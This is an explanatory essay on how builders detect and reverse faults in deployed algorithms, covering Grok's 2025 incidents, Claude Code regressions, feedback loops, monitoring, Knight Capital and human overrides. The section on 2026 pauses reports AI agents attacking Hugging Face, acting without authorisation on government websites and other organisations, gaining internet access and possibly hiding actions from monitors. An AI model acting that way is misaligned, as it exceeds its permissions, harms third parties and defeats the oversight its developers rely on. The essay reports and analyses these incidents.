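xAI's chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X. On May 14, 2025, someone changed its prompt to make it give a specific answer on a political topic. As 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) described, Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa even when a user asked about a baseball player's statistics. The behaviour stopped within hours. xAI said that the change was unauthorised and had circumvented its code review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company had given a similar explanation for an incident in February, as the news site The Decoder (2025) noted.

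Whoever made the May change to Grok may have got roughly the answers they wanted, but in many more places than they intended. xAI's problem was that it did not control who could adjust its system. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, change its review process and monitor the chatbot around the clock, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily.

Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI (2025) said that an update at about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7 had accidentally added old instructions, including ones telling Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". xAI didn't say what the update was for. Staff saw the replies the next morning and switched Grok off on X at about 3:13 PM, some 16 hours after the update.

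xAI's staff then ran experiments that removed instructions to find out which ones were responsible. As Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) relates, they blamed three lines that together made Grok ignore its core values in order to be engaging, and echo hateful posts. The company says it tests each new model and Grok's prompt before connecting them to X. But the July fault was in code that added text to the instructions, so a test of the model alone could not have caught it.

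The accident may be only part of the explanation. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the July 4 weekend xAI had deliberately told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. xAI removed that instruction on July 8, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Outsiders cannot tell how much the deliberate instruction contributed compared with the accidental ones.

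Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts. Prompts can still steer a model. The *New York Times* tested Grok and found, according to The Decoder, that xAI's updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half the questions by July 11. Its answers on social topics such as abortion still leaned left.

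### Smaller faults in 2026

Facebook's formula, ChatGPT's flattery and Grok's outbursts all drew wide attention. A fault that makes a system slightly worse can be harder to find. In 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, complained that its work had got worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic's account of its own product, traced the complaints to three changes.

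| What Anthropic did | Why | How long it lasted | How Anthropic found the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered the default amount of reasoning | Users were waiting too long | March 4 to April 7 | Users complained |
| Cleared old reasoning from idle sessions, but a bug kept clearing it on every turn | To let users resume faster | March 26 to April 10 | Users complained, and staff searched for over a week |
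| Told the model to keep its text short | The newest model was wordy | April 16 to April 20 | Staff removed prompt lines and ran more tests |

The bug got through human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. The instruction to write less had passed weeks of internal testing before a broader set of tests revealed a 3% drop in performance on one of them. A drop that small is hard to detect because, if a model solves about 70% of 500 independent tasks, chance alone typically moves its score by two percentage points.

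OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a fault that unfolded even more slowly. OpenAI had trained its models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality for users who chose it, and the reward signal happened to favour metaphors about goblins and other creatures. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to responses without that personality, partly because OpenAI used text from its models to train them further. Staff first clearly noticed the habit in November 2025. OpenAI eventually traced it to the Nerdy personality, which it retired in March 2026. By the time it found the cause, it had already started training its next model, GPT-5.5, which also had the habit.

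### When a system changes its own data

The goblins are a harmless case of a system producing the data that builders later use to train it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the broader problem of "performative" predictions, which influence the outcomes they are supposed to predict. For example, a bank may charge more interest to borrowers it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default.

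Suppose 6% of a group of borrowers would default at the ordinary interest rate. For each percentage point of default risk a model predicts, the bank charges enough extra interest to raise the actual default rate by half a point. A model fitted to old records predicts 6%, so the bank raises its rates and 9% default. The builder retrains the model, which now predicts 9%, and 10.5% default. Further retraining moves the prediction toward 12%, where it would match the outcome because 6 + 0.5 × 12 = 12.

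Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining it on the data it produces would give the same model. The builder would find the model accurate, although its own predictions cause half of the defaults it predicts.

Retraining does not always settle like this. If each percentage point of predicted risk raised the default rate by 1.5 points, the predictions would go from 6% to 15% to 28.5% and keep rising. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the measure of error has a suitable shape and the data do not respond too strongly to changes in the model. If either condition fails, retraining may never converge.

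Even a stable model isn't necessarily the most accurate one available. In one example, a coin's bias depends partly on the forecast, and the model with the lowest average error exaggerates the bias because that makes the coin more predictable. A builder who cares only about accuracy could similarly end up making people more predictable.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a reason to worry less about strong feedback. He assumes that part of the outcome, which he calls a stable signal, doesn't depend on the model, like the 6% of borrowers who would default anyway. He proves that retraining can recover the direction of that signal, however strong the feedback, if the builder adds a large enough penalty on big predictions.

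In the runaway example, a penalty that halves each new prediction makes the prediction settle at 12%, because (6 + 1.5 × 12) / 2 = 12. For a safer group with a base rate of 3%, it settles at 6%. The model ranks the two groups correctly, but their actual default rates are 24% and 12%, twice what it predicts. Correct ranking is enough for a video service that only needs to put better videos first, but a bank also needs accurate default rates to know its losses.

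Hardt also shows how a builder could measure the feedback. In the first bank example, predictions rose by 3 points and then by 1.5. The second rise was half the first, so the feedback strength is 0.5. If the economy shifts at the same time, this calculation doesn't isolate the model's effect.

His proofs also assume that every kind of case keeps appearing in the data, even if rarely. A bank that refuses everyone below 60 breaks that assumption, as does a police force that stops visiting a district.

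### Two districts with equal crime

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but a police force starts with 60 recorded incidents in one and 40 in the other. Every day, a program sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded incidents, and the patrol records one more there. After 100 days, the totals are 160 and 40. The first district's share has risen from 60% to 80%, although crime was equal throughout. The patrol found crime every day, so the program appears to work perfectly when judged by its own data.

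If the force had chosen the district by tossing a coin each day, it would have expected about 110 records in one district and 90 in the other by day 100, and each district's share would have kept moving towards half.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses a less rigid rule that picks a district at random in proportion to its recorded crime. If the districts have equal crime, each one's share of patrols settles at a level that depends on chance and the starting records. A force that started with 60 recorded crimes in one district and 40 in the other would, on average, keep sending 60% of its patrols to the first. The rule does much worse when crime rates differ. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding crime in one district and 11% in the other, all patrols eventually go to the second.

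Crimes that residents report weaken this loop, because they enter the records whether or not a patrol is there. Under Ensign and colleagues' formula, the district with slightly less crime ends up with about 38% of patrols if residents' reports have a tenth of the weight, and about 46% if they have half. The second figure is close to the 48% that the district's share of crime would justify.

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed a trial of police patrols in three Los Angeles divisions between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map of target areas drawn up by either an algorithm or a crime analyst, chosen at random, and didn't know which they had. The proportions of arrests by racial or ethnic group did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests inside the target areas roughly doubled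 on algorithm days, but those areas also had more crime, and the number of arrests per crime was similar or lower.

This is reassuring about that program, which forecast burglaries and car crime from reported incidents, not arrests. Brantingham and colleagues say pessimism may be warranted for programs that rely on arrests. Their trial compared the algorithm with analysts, so it could not reveal a bias that both shared. No division took part for more than eight months. Mohler had helped develop the forecasting method.

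### How much control a reversal shows

OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, and xAI switched Grok off within hours, so both companies could still reverse what they had done. But neither foresaw the effect, and both acted only after the public had seen it. They had much less control over whether the fault occurred than over how long it lasted once they knew about it.

Builders seem to have found the more conspicuous faults sooner. Grok's praise for Hitler lasted 16 hours, ChatGPT's flattery about five days, Claude Code's faults up to five weeks and the goblins at least four months. These are only a few cases, and the Facebook case shows that builders don't always correct a fault they know about. Somebody also had to notice each case and choose to describe it, so these cases can't show how often adjustments go wrong. A later section covers how well monitoring catches failures.

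Builders can quickly restore an earlier threshold, ranking formula, prompt or saved copy of a model, but they cannot undo what people did in the meantime. A user may have already acted on a flattering chatbot's advice, and a political party that has learned that attacks get attention may keep attacking after the ranking formula changes. Many of Grok's replies from May were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, but people had already read them.

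The effects of a change on the data can also remain after the change is reversed. If the police force in the example went back to the program it used on day one, the program would still send the patrol to the first district, because that district now has 160 records and the second has 40. To even them out, the force would have to send the patrol to the second district every day for 120 days, longer than the fault had lasted. It could delete the extra records only if it knew which ones they were, and deleting them would not undo any arrests.

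Grok's outburst also turned up in its own web searches. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet, and some searches found the "MechaHitler" meme, according to an xAI explanation that the programmer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog a week after the outburst. xAI edited the prompt again.

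## Does monitoring catch failures in time to act?

Users noticed ChatGPT's flattery and Claude Code's decline before either company had traced the fault. Builders and deployers monitor their systems hoping to find such problems before users do. For monitoring to work, a program must measure something about the system, an alarm must go off if the measurement looks wrong, a person must work out what the alarm means, someone with authority must decide what to do, and the decision must take effect before the harm occurs.

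### One morning at the bank

Suppose the bank lends online and pays out each loan four hours after approving it. At 9:00 one morning, a data supplier starts putting applicants' annual incomes in the field for monthly incomes. Applicants now appear to earn twelve times their actual income, so the model approves nearly all of them.

| Link | What happens | Finished at |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | A program counts the past hour's approvals | 10:00 |
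| Alarm | The count is far above normal, so the program pages the analyst on duty | 10:05 |
| Understanding | The analyst finds the wrong incomes | 11:30 |
| Authority | The head of lending agrees to suspend automated lending | 11:45 |
| Effect | Engineers stop the approvals and block the payments in the queue | 12:15 |

The bank would pay out the first bad loan at 13:00, so it has 45 minutes to spare. If the program counted approvals only at midnight, the alarm would come eleven hours after that payment, too late for even a faster analyst to stop it. The bank would also lose money if the alarm went to a mailbox that the analyst reads after lunch, or if the only person who can suspend lending were on a plane.

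People can act in time only if the delays add up to less than the time until harm. In this chain they total three and a quarter hours. That is fast enough for drift that costs the bank a little more each month, but much too slow for a trading program that can lose a fortune in minutes.

### What engineers can measure

In *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 engineers responsible for machine learning models deployed in applications including chatbots, autonomous vehicles and finance. The most direct way to monitor a model is to compare its predictions with what happened, but outcomes are often known late. One engineer said that feedback took at least two weeks and sometimes never came.

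Some companies pay people to label live cases with the right answer. One spent two to three years setting this up. Another hired freelancers to label about 20 cases a day, which is cheap but reveals problems slowly. With 20 labels a day, the measured daily accuracy of a model that is 90% accurate typically varies by about seven percentage points by chance, so a fall to 80% could take several days to detect.

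While they wait for outcomes, engineers watch a model's inputs and predictions. They check that values stay within bounds and that columns aren't empty. One engineer described noticing that data meant to cover 50 states covered only 40. Checks like these are good at finding broken data, and a check on income would have caught the fault at the bank immediately.

Drift is harder to detect. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 people in 11 countries who work with such systems. To look for drift, respondents typically compared recent data with older data, using methods such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The bank could use this test to find the income below which the share of applicants has changed the most. If 30% of last year's applicants earned under €20,000 but 45% of this month's do, and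 the difference is no larger at any other income, the result is 15 percentage points.

Whether a 15-point gap sets off an alarm depends on the number of applicants. With 200 people in each sample, chance alone produces a gap of about 14 points or more one time in twenty. With 20,000 in each, that gap shrinks to about 1.4 points, so a large lender using the usual one-in-twenty cut-off will get alarms about changes too small to matter.

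A change in the inputs also does not show that a model has become less accurate. In the landline example from the first section, a drift test would have detected the falling share of applicants with landlines long before any repayment data came in, and an analyst could then have asked whether it mattered. But if that share had stayed the same and a landline had merely stopped being a sign of a settled address, the inputs would have looked the same, and only repayment data could have revealed the fault.

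The engineers in Shankar and colleagues' study found late outcomes a serious problem, whereas Naveed and colleagues concluded that missing labels were not a major concern. But only about 31 of Naveed and colleagues' respondents described any challenges, and many of the faults that respondents reported, such as slow responses and overloaded servers, can be detected without outcome data.

### Alarms that nobody answers

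Engineers have to decide what value of a measurement should set off an alarm. An engineer at a large company told Shankar and colleagues that no one knew how to choose these thresholds. Many engineers put alarms on every input and every prediction, which can produce more alarms than anyone can investigate.

False alarms can lead a team to miss real faults. A team that runs 200 checks a day, each of which goes off by mistake one day in a hundred, gets two false alarms a day. If a real fault turns up every two months, the team gets about 120 false alarms for each real one. It is then reasonable to ignore any particular alarm, but a team that ignores them all will miss every fault. Raising the thresholds would reduce the false alarms but delay some of the real ones.

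People who receive too many false alarms start to ignore or silence them, which is known as alarm fatigue. One of Shankar and colleagues' interviewees ignored most alerts, estimated that 90% needed no immediate action, and could recall only one in years that had been worth getting up for at night. Experienced engineers often preferred to keep a noisy alarm and interpret it themselves, because they knew the system's usual patterns. New staff lacked this knowledge, and at one company they panicked during their first two turns on call, so the company had them shadow a colleague until they learned what to look for.

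That company was also building a tool to filter alerts by how often engineers had acted on similar ones. In an earlier version of the study, *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), the engineer gave the example of an alert that staff had ignored 45% of the roughly 1,000 times it appeared. A filter like this could save a lot of work, but it learns from what tired people did. If they wrongly ignored a kind of alert, the filter may hide it from later engineers.

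Staff turnover is also a problem, because an alarm can keep going off after the person who understood it has left. Several engineers said that colleagues struggled to interpret a check's bounds once the person who had set them was gone.

Engineers other than these 18 report similar problems. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review that draws on eight interview studies with 126 participants and seven surveys with 720, also lists alert quality and thresholds among the main difficulties.

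In Naveed and colleagues' survey, 77% of respondents said they monitored their systems, including 19% who did it by hand and 9% who relied on users' reports. Only 16% said that finding and fixing a fault took less than a day, while 44% said it took one or two days and about 40% said three days to more than a week. These times cover both detection and repair, so it is unclear which step was slow.

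About three-quarters of those who monitored had encountered faults in use, compared with about half of those who didn't. Monitoring probably reveals faults that other teams miss, but teams may also start monitoring because they have had trouble. The researchers recruited mainly through social media and a paid panel, so the sample may not be typical. An earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which Naveed and colleagues cite, found that most models in use had no monitoring.

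### A hospital alarm that needed checking

Some learned models serve as alarms. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Studies link each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

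Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model, and hospitals commonly install such tools without first checking them on their own patients. Andrew Wong and co-authors published an outside check in 2021, three years after the model's release. It was one of several that found the model poor at distinguishing patients who would develop sepsis from those who wouldn't.

The usual measure is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* lists results from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside checks of the model's first version.

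The model may have performed poorly partly because it used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a score that rises afterwards adds little. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses a different kind of model trained on each hospital's past patients.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the old and new versions of the model on about 227,000 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version scored 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one 0.65 to 0.84. When the new version was right, it typically crossed the warning threshold 1.4 to 7.1 hours before staff first ordered antibiotics or relevant tests, depending on the health system.

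It still produced many false alarms, mainly because sepsis is rare. At the University of Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 patients in the study developed it. A threshold low enough to catch 25 of them also flagged roughly 163 patients who did not develop sepsis, so only 13% of flagged patients developed it. In the other three systems, 20 to 26% did. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also varied, from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many patients or give its nurses too many alerts to handle.

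Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals test the sepsis prediction model locally and silence repeated alerts for the same patient. They measured how well the model predicts sepsis, so their results can't show whether its warnings save lives. They also excluded the 10 to 30% of cases in which patients met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available.

According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version by August 2025, but more than 100 organisations still used the first. Any of these could have switched it off. Some may have good reasons for keeping it, such as the cost of training a replacement, but published evidence of a fault does not guarantee that anyone will act on it.

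### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A broker has much less time than a hospital to act on a failure. Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost over $460 million because of 45 minutes of unwanted trading on August 1, 2012, or about $10 million a minute. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes what happened. The order was part of a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

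Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. Starting on July 27, it installed new router code in stages on eight servers, but a technician missed one server and nobody checked. That server still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. When orders meant for the new code reached that server on August 1, they activated the old code, which no longer detected when an order had been filled and so kept trading. While processing 212 customer orders, the router traded more than 397 million shares.

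Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30. Beginning at about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the router and an error in the old code. Nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the emails as alarms, and staff generally did not review such messages as they arrived. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the loss by including the emails in its monitoring. That is easier to see in hindsight, because staff who usually ignore a type of message have little reason to think a new one is different.

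When trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account. Knight had set a $2 million limit for that account but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the router. Its main risk-monitoring tool didn't display the limits or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy, so staff could see that something was wrong but couldn't identify the problem.

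Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technology staff searched for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and the old code then started up on those servers too.

Knight's staff needed to understand the fault to repair it, but they could have disconnected the router simply because an account was far over its limit. A firm can also have a program stop trading automatically once losses or positions reach a limit, as Knight already did for certain strategies of one trading group. An automatic stop will sometimes halt legitimate trading, but a few mistaken stops would have cost Knight far less than a router losing $10 million a minute. A later section covers rules that require a kill switch.

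Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data for live price quotes, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system involved but did not broadly review whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges over the 2012 loss.

### Pauses at AI developers in 2026

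Knight's staff saw the trouble as it happened, but OpenAI took about a week to link its own AI agents to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack took place on July 11–13, 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report on the incident.

OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models, as Heath (2026) reported on August 18 in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In late September it disclosed that it was investigating several incidents from the summer in which its agents had acted unexpectedly on US government websites. Within hours, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, it announced another pause and said it expected to need more in future.

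OpenAI later gave a different reason for the September pause, saying that a research model had gained limited internet access that month. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause ended on October 1, so it must have begun around September 20, before the public announcement. OpenAI appears to have acted much faster on this incident than on the one in July. But it did not announce that training had resumed until October 23, so the public could have believed for three weeks that training was still paused.

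By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It had been reviewing its models' activity since July. Such a review, which is part of the systemic layer of oversight described in the first section, can prevent repeat incidents but comes too late to protect the organisations it identifies.

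METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reported in October that they had found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions out of its monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI also said that its own tests had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. That finding is fairly narrow, since it does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

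OpenAI could stop training at any time, and did so twice. In July it did not know it needed to, and a pause after July 20 could not undo an attack that had ended a week earlier. Knight could also have disconnected its router at any time, but its staff did not know when they should. By contrast, when hospitals kept Epic's first model after the outside checks, the evidence was already available.

A developer can also delay training without waiting for an incident. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Smaller-scale research continued. Amodei said the company needed to strengthen its safeguards first and that no safety incident had caused the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

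### Faults caught early, and faults nobody hears about

OpenAI also found a problem before a release. Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. By December the company was widening access to its Astra models, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, but that does not show what happened to the shelved version.

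The engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed described more ordinary successes. Several companies release a new model to test systems first, then to growing groups of customers, and an engineer reviews the results before each step. One interviewee said this catches problems "before they've met customers". Engineers also keep an older or simpler model ready in case the new one fails, and add past failures to the tests that later versions must pass.

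Releasing code in stages helps only if each stage runs the part that is broken. Knight also installed its code in stages, but the trading programme it was written for didn't begin until August 1, so the fault couldn't appear in the earlier stages.

When monitoring catches a fault in time, the public rarely hears about it, which makes monitoring look worse than it is. If an industry had 1,000 serious faults a year and its monitors caught 99% of them in time, the public would hear about ten disasters and none of the 990 successes. If another industry had only 20 faults and caught half, the public would also hear about ten disasters. People outside can't tell the two industries apart by counting disasters, because they don't know how many faults there were.

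Some failures remain hidden, which makes monitoring look better than it is. Knight's loss appeared in its accounts, and Hugging Face could report an attack, but a learned model that gets slightly worse may leave no such trace. One engineer told Shankar and colleagues about a data field in which half the expected entries had been missing for a "long time". Another recalled a bug that a colleague happened to spot while reading the code. The model's training accuracy had looked high, and the engineer knew of no other way the team would have found the bug.

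## Do people override algorithms at the right moments?

People monitor an algorithm to find faults across many cases, but they override it one case at a time. Overrides help only if the operator picks the right cases, so she can keep the final say without improving the results.

### When overriding helps

Suppose an algorithm makes yes-or-no decisions, so overriding a wrong decision makes it right and overriding a right one makes it wrong. Let e be the share of cases the algorithm gets wrong. A person overrides a share h of those errors and a share f of the correct outputs. She mends e × h of all cases and spoils (1 − e) × f, so her overrides improve the results only if

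h / f > (1 − e) / e.

Suppose an algorithm decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 10% of them wrong. A loan officer overrides 40% of the errors and 5% of the correct decisions. She corrects 40 of the 100 errors but adds 45 new ones by overriding correct decisions, so the bank ends up with 105 errors instead of 100. She is eight times as likely to override an error as a correct decision, which takes skill. But the algorithm makes nine correct decisions for every error, so she would need to be more than nine times as likely for her overrides to reduce the total.

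| Algorithm's error rate | Errors mended | Correct decisions spoiled | Errors before and after | h/f must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 120 | 35 | 300 → 215 | 2.3 |
| 10% | 40 | 45 | 100 → 105 | 9 |
| 2% | 8 | 49 | 20 → 61 | 49 |

The same officer helps a great deal when the algorithm is poor but does harm when it is excellent, so she may start making decisions worse after the builder improves the model, even if she works exactly as before. The first section suggested that people show control when they target errors better than random interventions would. She easily passes that test at every error rate in the table, but she still makes the bank's decisions worse with the two better algorithms.

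Her overrides reduce the total number of errors only if more than half of them are right. When the algorithm has a 10% error rate, only 40 of her 85 overrides are right. If she overrode only the cases she was surest about, she might correct 20 errors (20%) and spoil 9 correct decisions (1%).

The condition treats all errors as equally bad. If correcting a wrong decision did twice as much good as spoiling a correct one did harm, her 40 corrections would outweigh her 45 mistakes. The same arithmetic applies to a doctor checking a diagnosis or a person approving an AI agent's actions.

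### Screeners who saw the wrong scores

It is hard to measure h and f in real work because people seldom know which outputs were wrong. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers an unusual chance to measure them. Screeners on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a model showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from administrative records. The highest-risk reports were also labeled "mandatory", and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close one without an investigation. The fault made some database queries return zeros, so some scores were wrong, though usually not by much.

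De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those screeners had seen, using data on 11,802 referrals from before and after the launch. Screeners paid attention to the tool. After the launch, they still investigated about 45% of calls, but chose more of the high-scoring ones and fewer of the low-scoring ones.

The screeners didn't follow the score blindly, however. Among calls that showed a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and only about 30% of the rest. When social workers visited the families, they accepted more than half of the first group for services, compared with 15% of the second. The screeners had probably noticed real danger that the score missed.

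The screeners were less good at catching scores that were too high. They closed 34% of the calls labelled mandatory without an investigation, and 43% of the calls that carried the label by mistake. At those rates, about 40% of the labels would have had to be wrong for most of the overrides to be corrections, which seems unlikely when most scores were right or nearly right. This calculation slightly understates how well the screeners did, because the county never meant the score to be the final decision. A screener may have a good reason to close a call with a correct high score, such as a recent investigation of the same family.

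De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the screeners did as well as they did. They had information from the call itself, they could look up the correct records in a separate system, and they had learned the job before the tool arrived. The study can't show which reason mattered most, and staff hired after the tool arrived might do worse. The fault was also fairly easy to catch, since the true inputs were available on another screen. Screeners would have less to go on if a model drew the wrong conclusion from correct inputs.

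The screeners corrected individual cases, apparently without realising that the tool was broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners might have spotted the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, though they might also have trusted that display and stopped checking the records.

### Bail judges who did worse than the algorithm

In many US courts, judges see an algorithm's estimate of the risk when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where the algorithm also recommended release or detention. The judges could override the recommendations for any reason and did so in 18% of cases, rejecting 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

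These overrides are hard to check for the same reason that refused loans are. A detained defendant cannot miss a court date or commit a crime outside, so nobody finds out whether the judge was right to detain him. A lenient judge will also see more misconduct simply because she releases more people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants.

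The researchers estimated the algorithm's misconduct rate by using the fact that judges on the same shift received cases more or less at random. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain risk score, 14% of those released commit misconduct when judges release 80%, and 15% do when judges release 90%. Extending the line suggests that the rate would be 16% if the algorithm released everyone below that score. The researchers can then compare this rate with that of a judge who has the same overall release rate.

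Across 37,855 cases and 62 judges, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones, and for similar-looking defendants. The difference seems to have been in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, becoming much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants. The two groups had similar years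 of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

It would be a weak defence of these judges to say they had goals other than the lowest misconduct rate, because the law in this city doesn't allow that, and the results were similar when Angelova and colleagues looked only at missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. A better defence is that the judges had little chance to learn anything useful. They generally decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted under five minutes, and typically asked the defendant no questions. Judges who spend longer on each case might do better.

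Algorithmic recommendations can influence judges even when the judges have the final say. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges received an explicit recommendation with cases in which they didn't. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. As McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*, judges changed their decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same. Albright's results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, who may, for example, expect less blame for releasing someone if the algorithm recommended it.

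Elections also affect how often judges override algorithms. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that just before a vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges went back to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct rates hardly changed. A judge's override rate can evidently change a lot without her judgement getting better or worse.

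### Merchants and hiring managers

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, by Kesavan and Kushwaha, describes an experiment at a car parts retailer. The merchants who managed its products could override a data-driven tool, and their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. The overrides increased profitability for products whose sales were still growing but reduced it for mature and declining ones.

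Merchants can probably override the tool more successfully for newer products. The tool has little sales history for these products, so it probably makes more errors, and merchants are more likely to know something that the data don't yet contain. The retailer might earn more if it let merchants override the tool only for newer products, but merchants would then lose the final say over older ones.

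Evidence from hiring is less conclusive, because the overrides weren't randomly assigned. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that recruited for the same kind of low-skilled service job. Applicants took an online test that rated them green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they preferred. The firms mainly wanted people who would stay, since half of those who left did so within about 99 days, after several weeks of paid training.

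People hired with the test stayed about 25% longer than people hired without it. The researchers asked whether managers improved on the test by making exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired. They calculated each manager's exception rate by dividing the number of exceptions she made by the most she could have made. If a manager has three green applicants, two yellow ones and two jobs, the most she can make is six, by hiring both yellows over all three greens. If she hires one green and one yellow, she hires the yellow over the two remaining greens. That counts as two exceptions, so her rate is 2/6, or 33%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

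Among 91,000 hires handled by 445 managers, the managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. If they had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, their hires should have stayed longer. The researchers also did not find that these hires were more productive while they stayed, at least in the firms that recorded output per hour.

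The main weakness is that Hoffman and colleagues knew who was hired but not who had received an offer. A manager whose green applicants all took other jobs would appear to have ignored the test. The study also compares managers, not individual decisions, so many individual exceptions could have been good. But the comparison makes it hard to believe that managers overruled the test only when they knew better.

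### Better than people alone, worse than the best

The hiring managers did better with the test than without it, and those who followed it more closely did better still. Laboratory experiments show much the same pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, which gave 370 comparisons. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In over 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

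The researchers expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.23. The second comparison is demanding because the researchers could pick the better performer after seeing the results, while a hospital has to choose beforehand.

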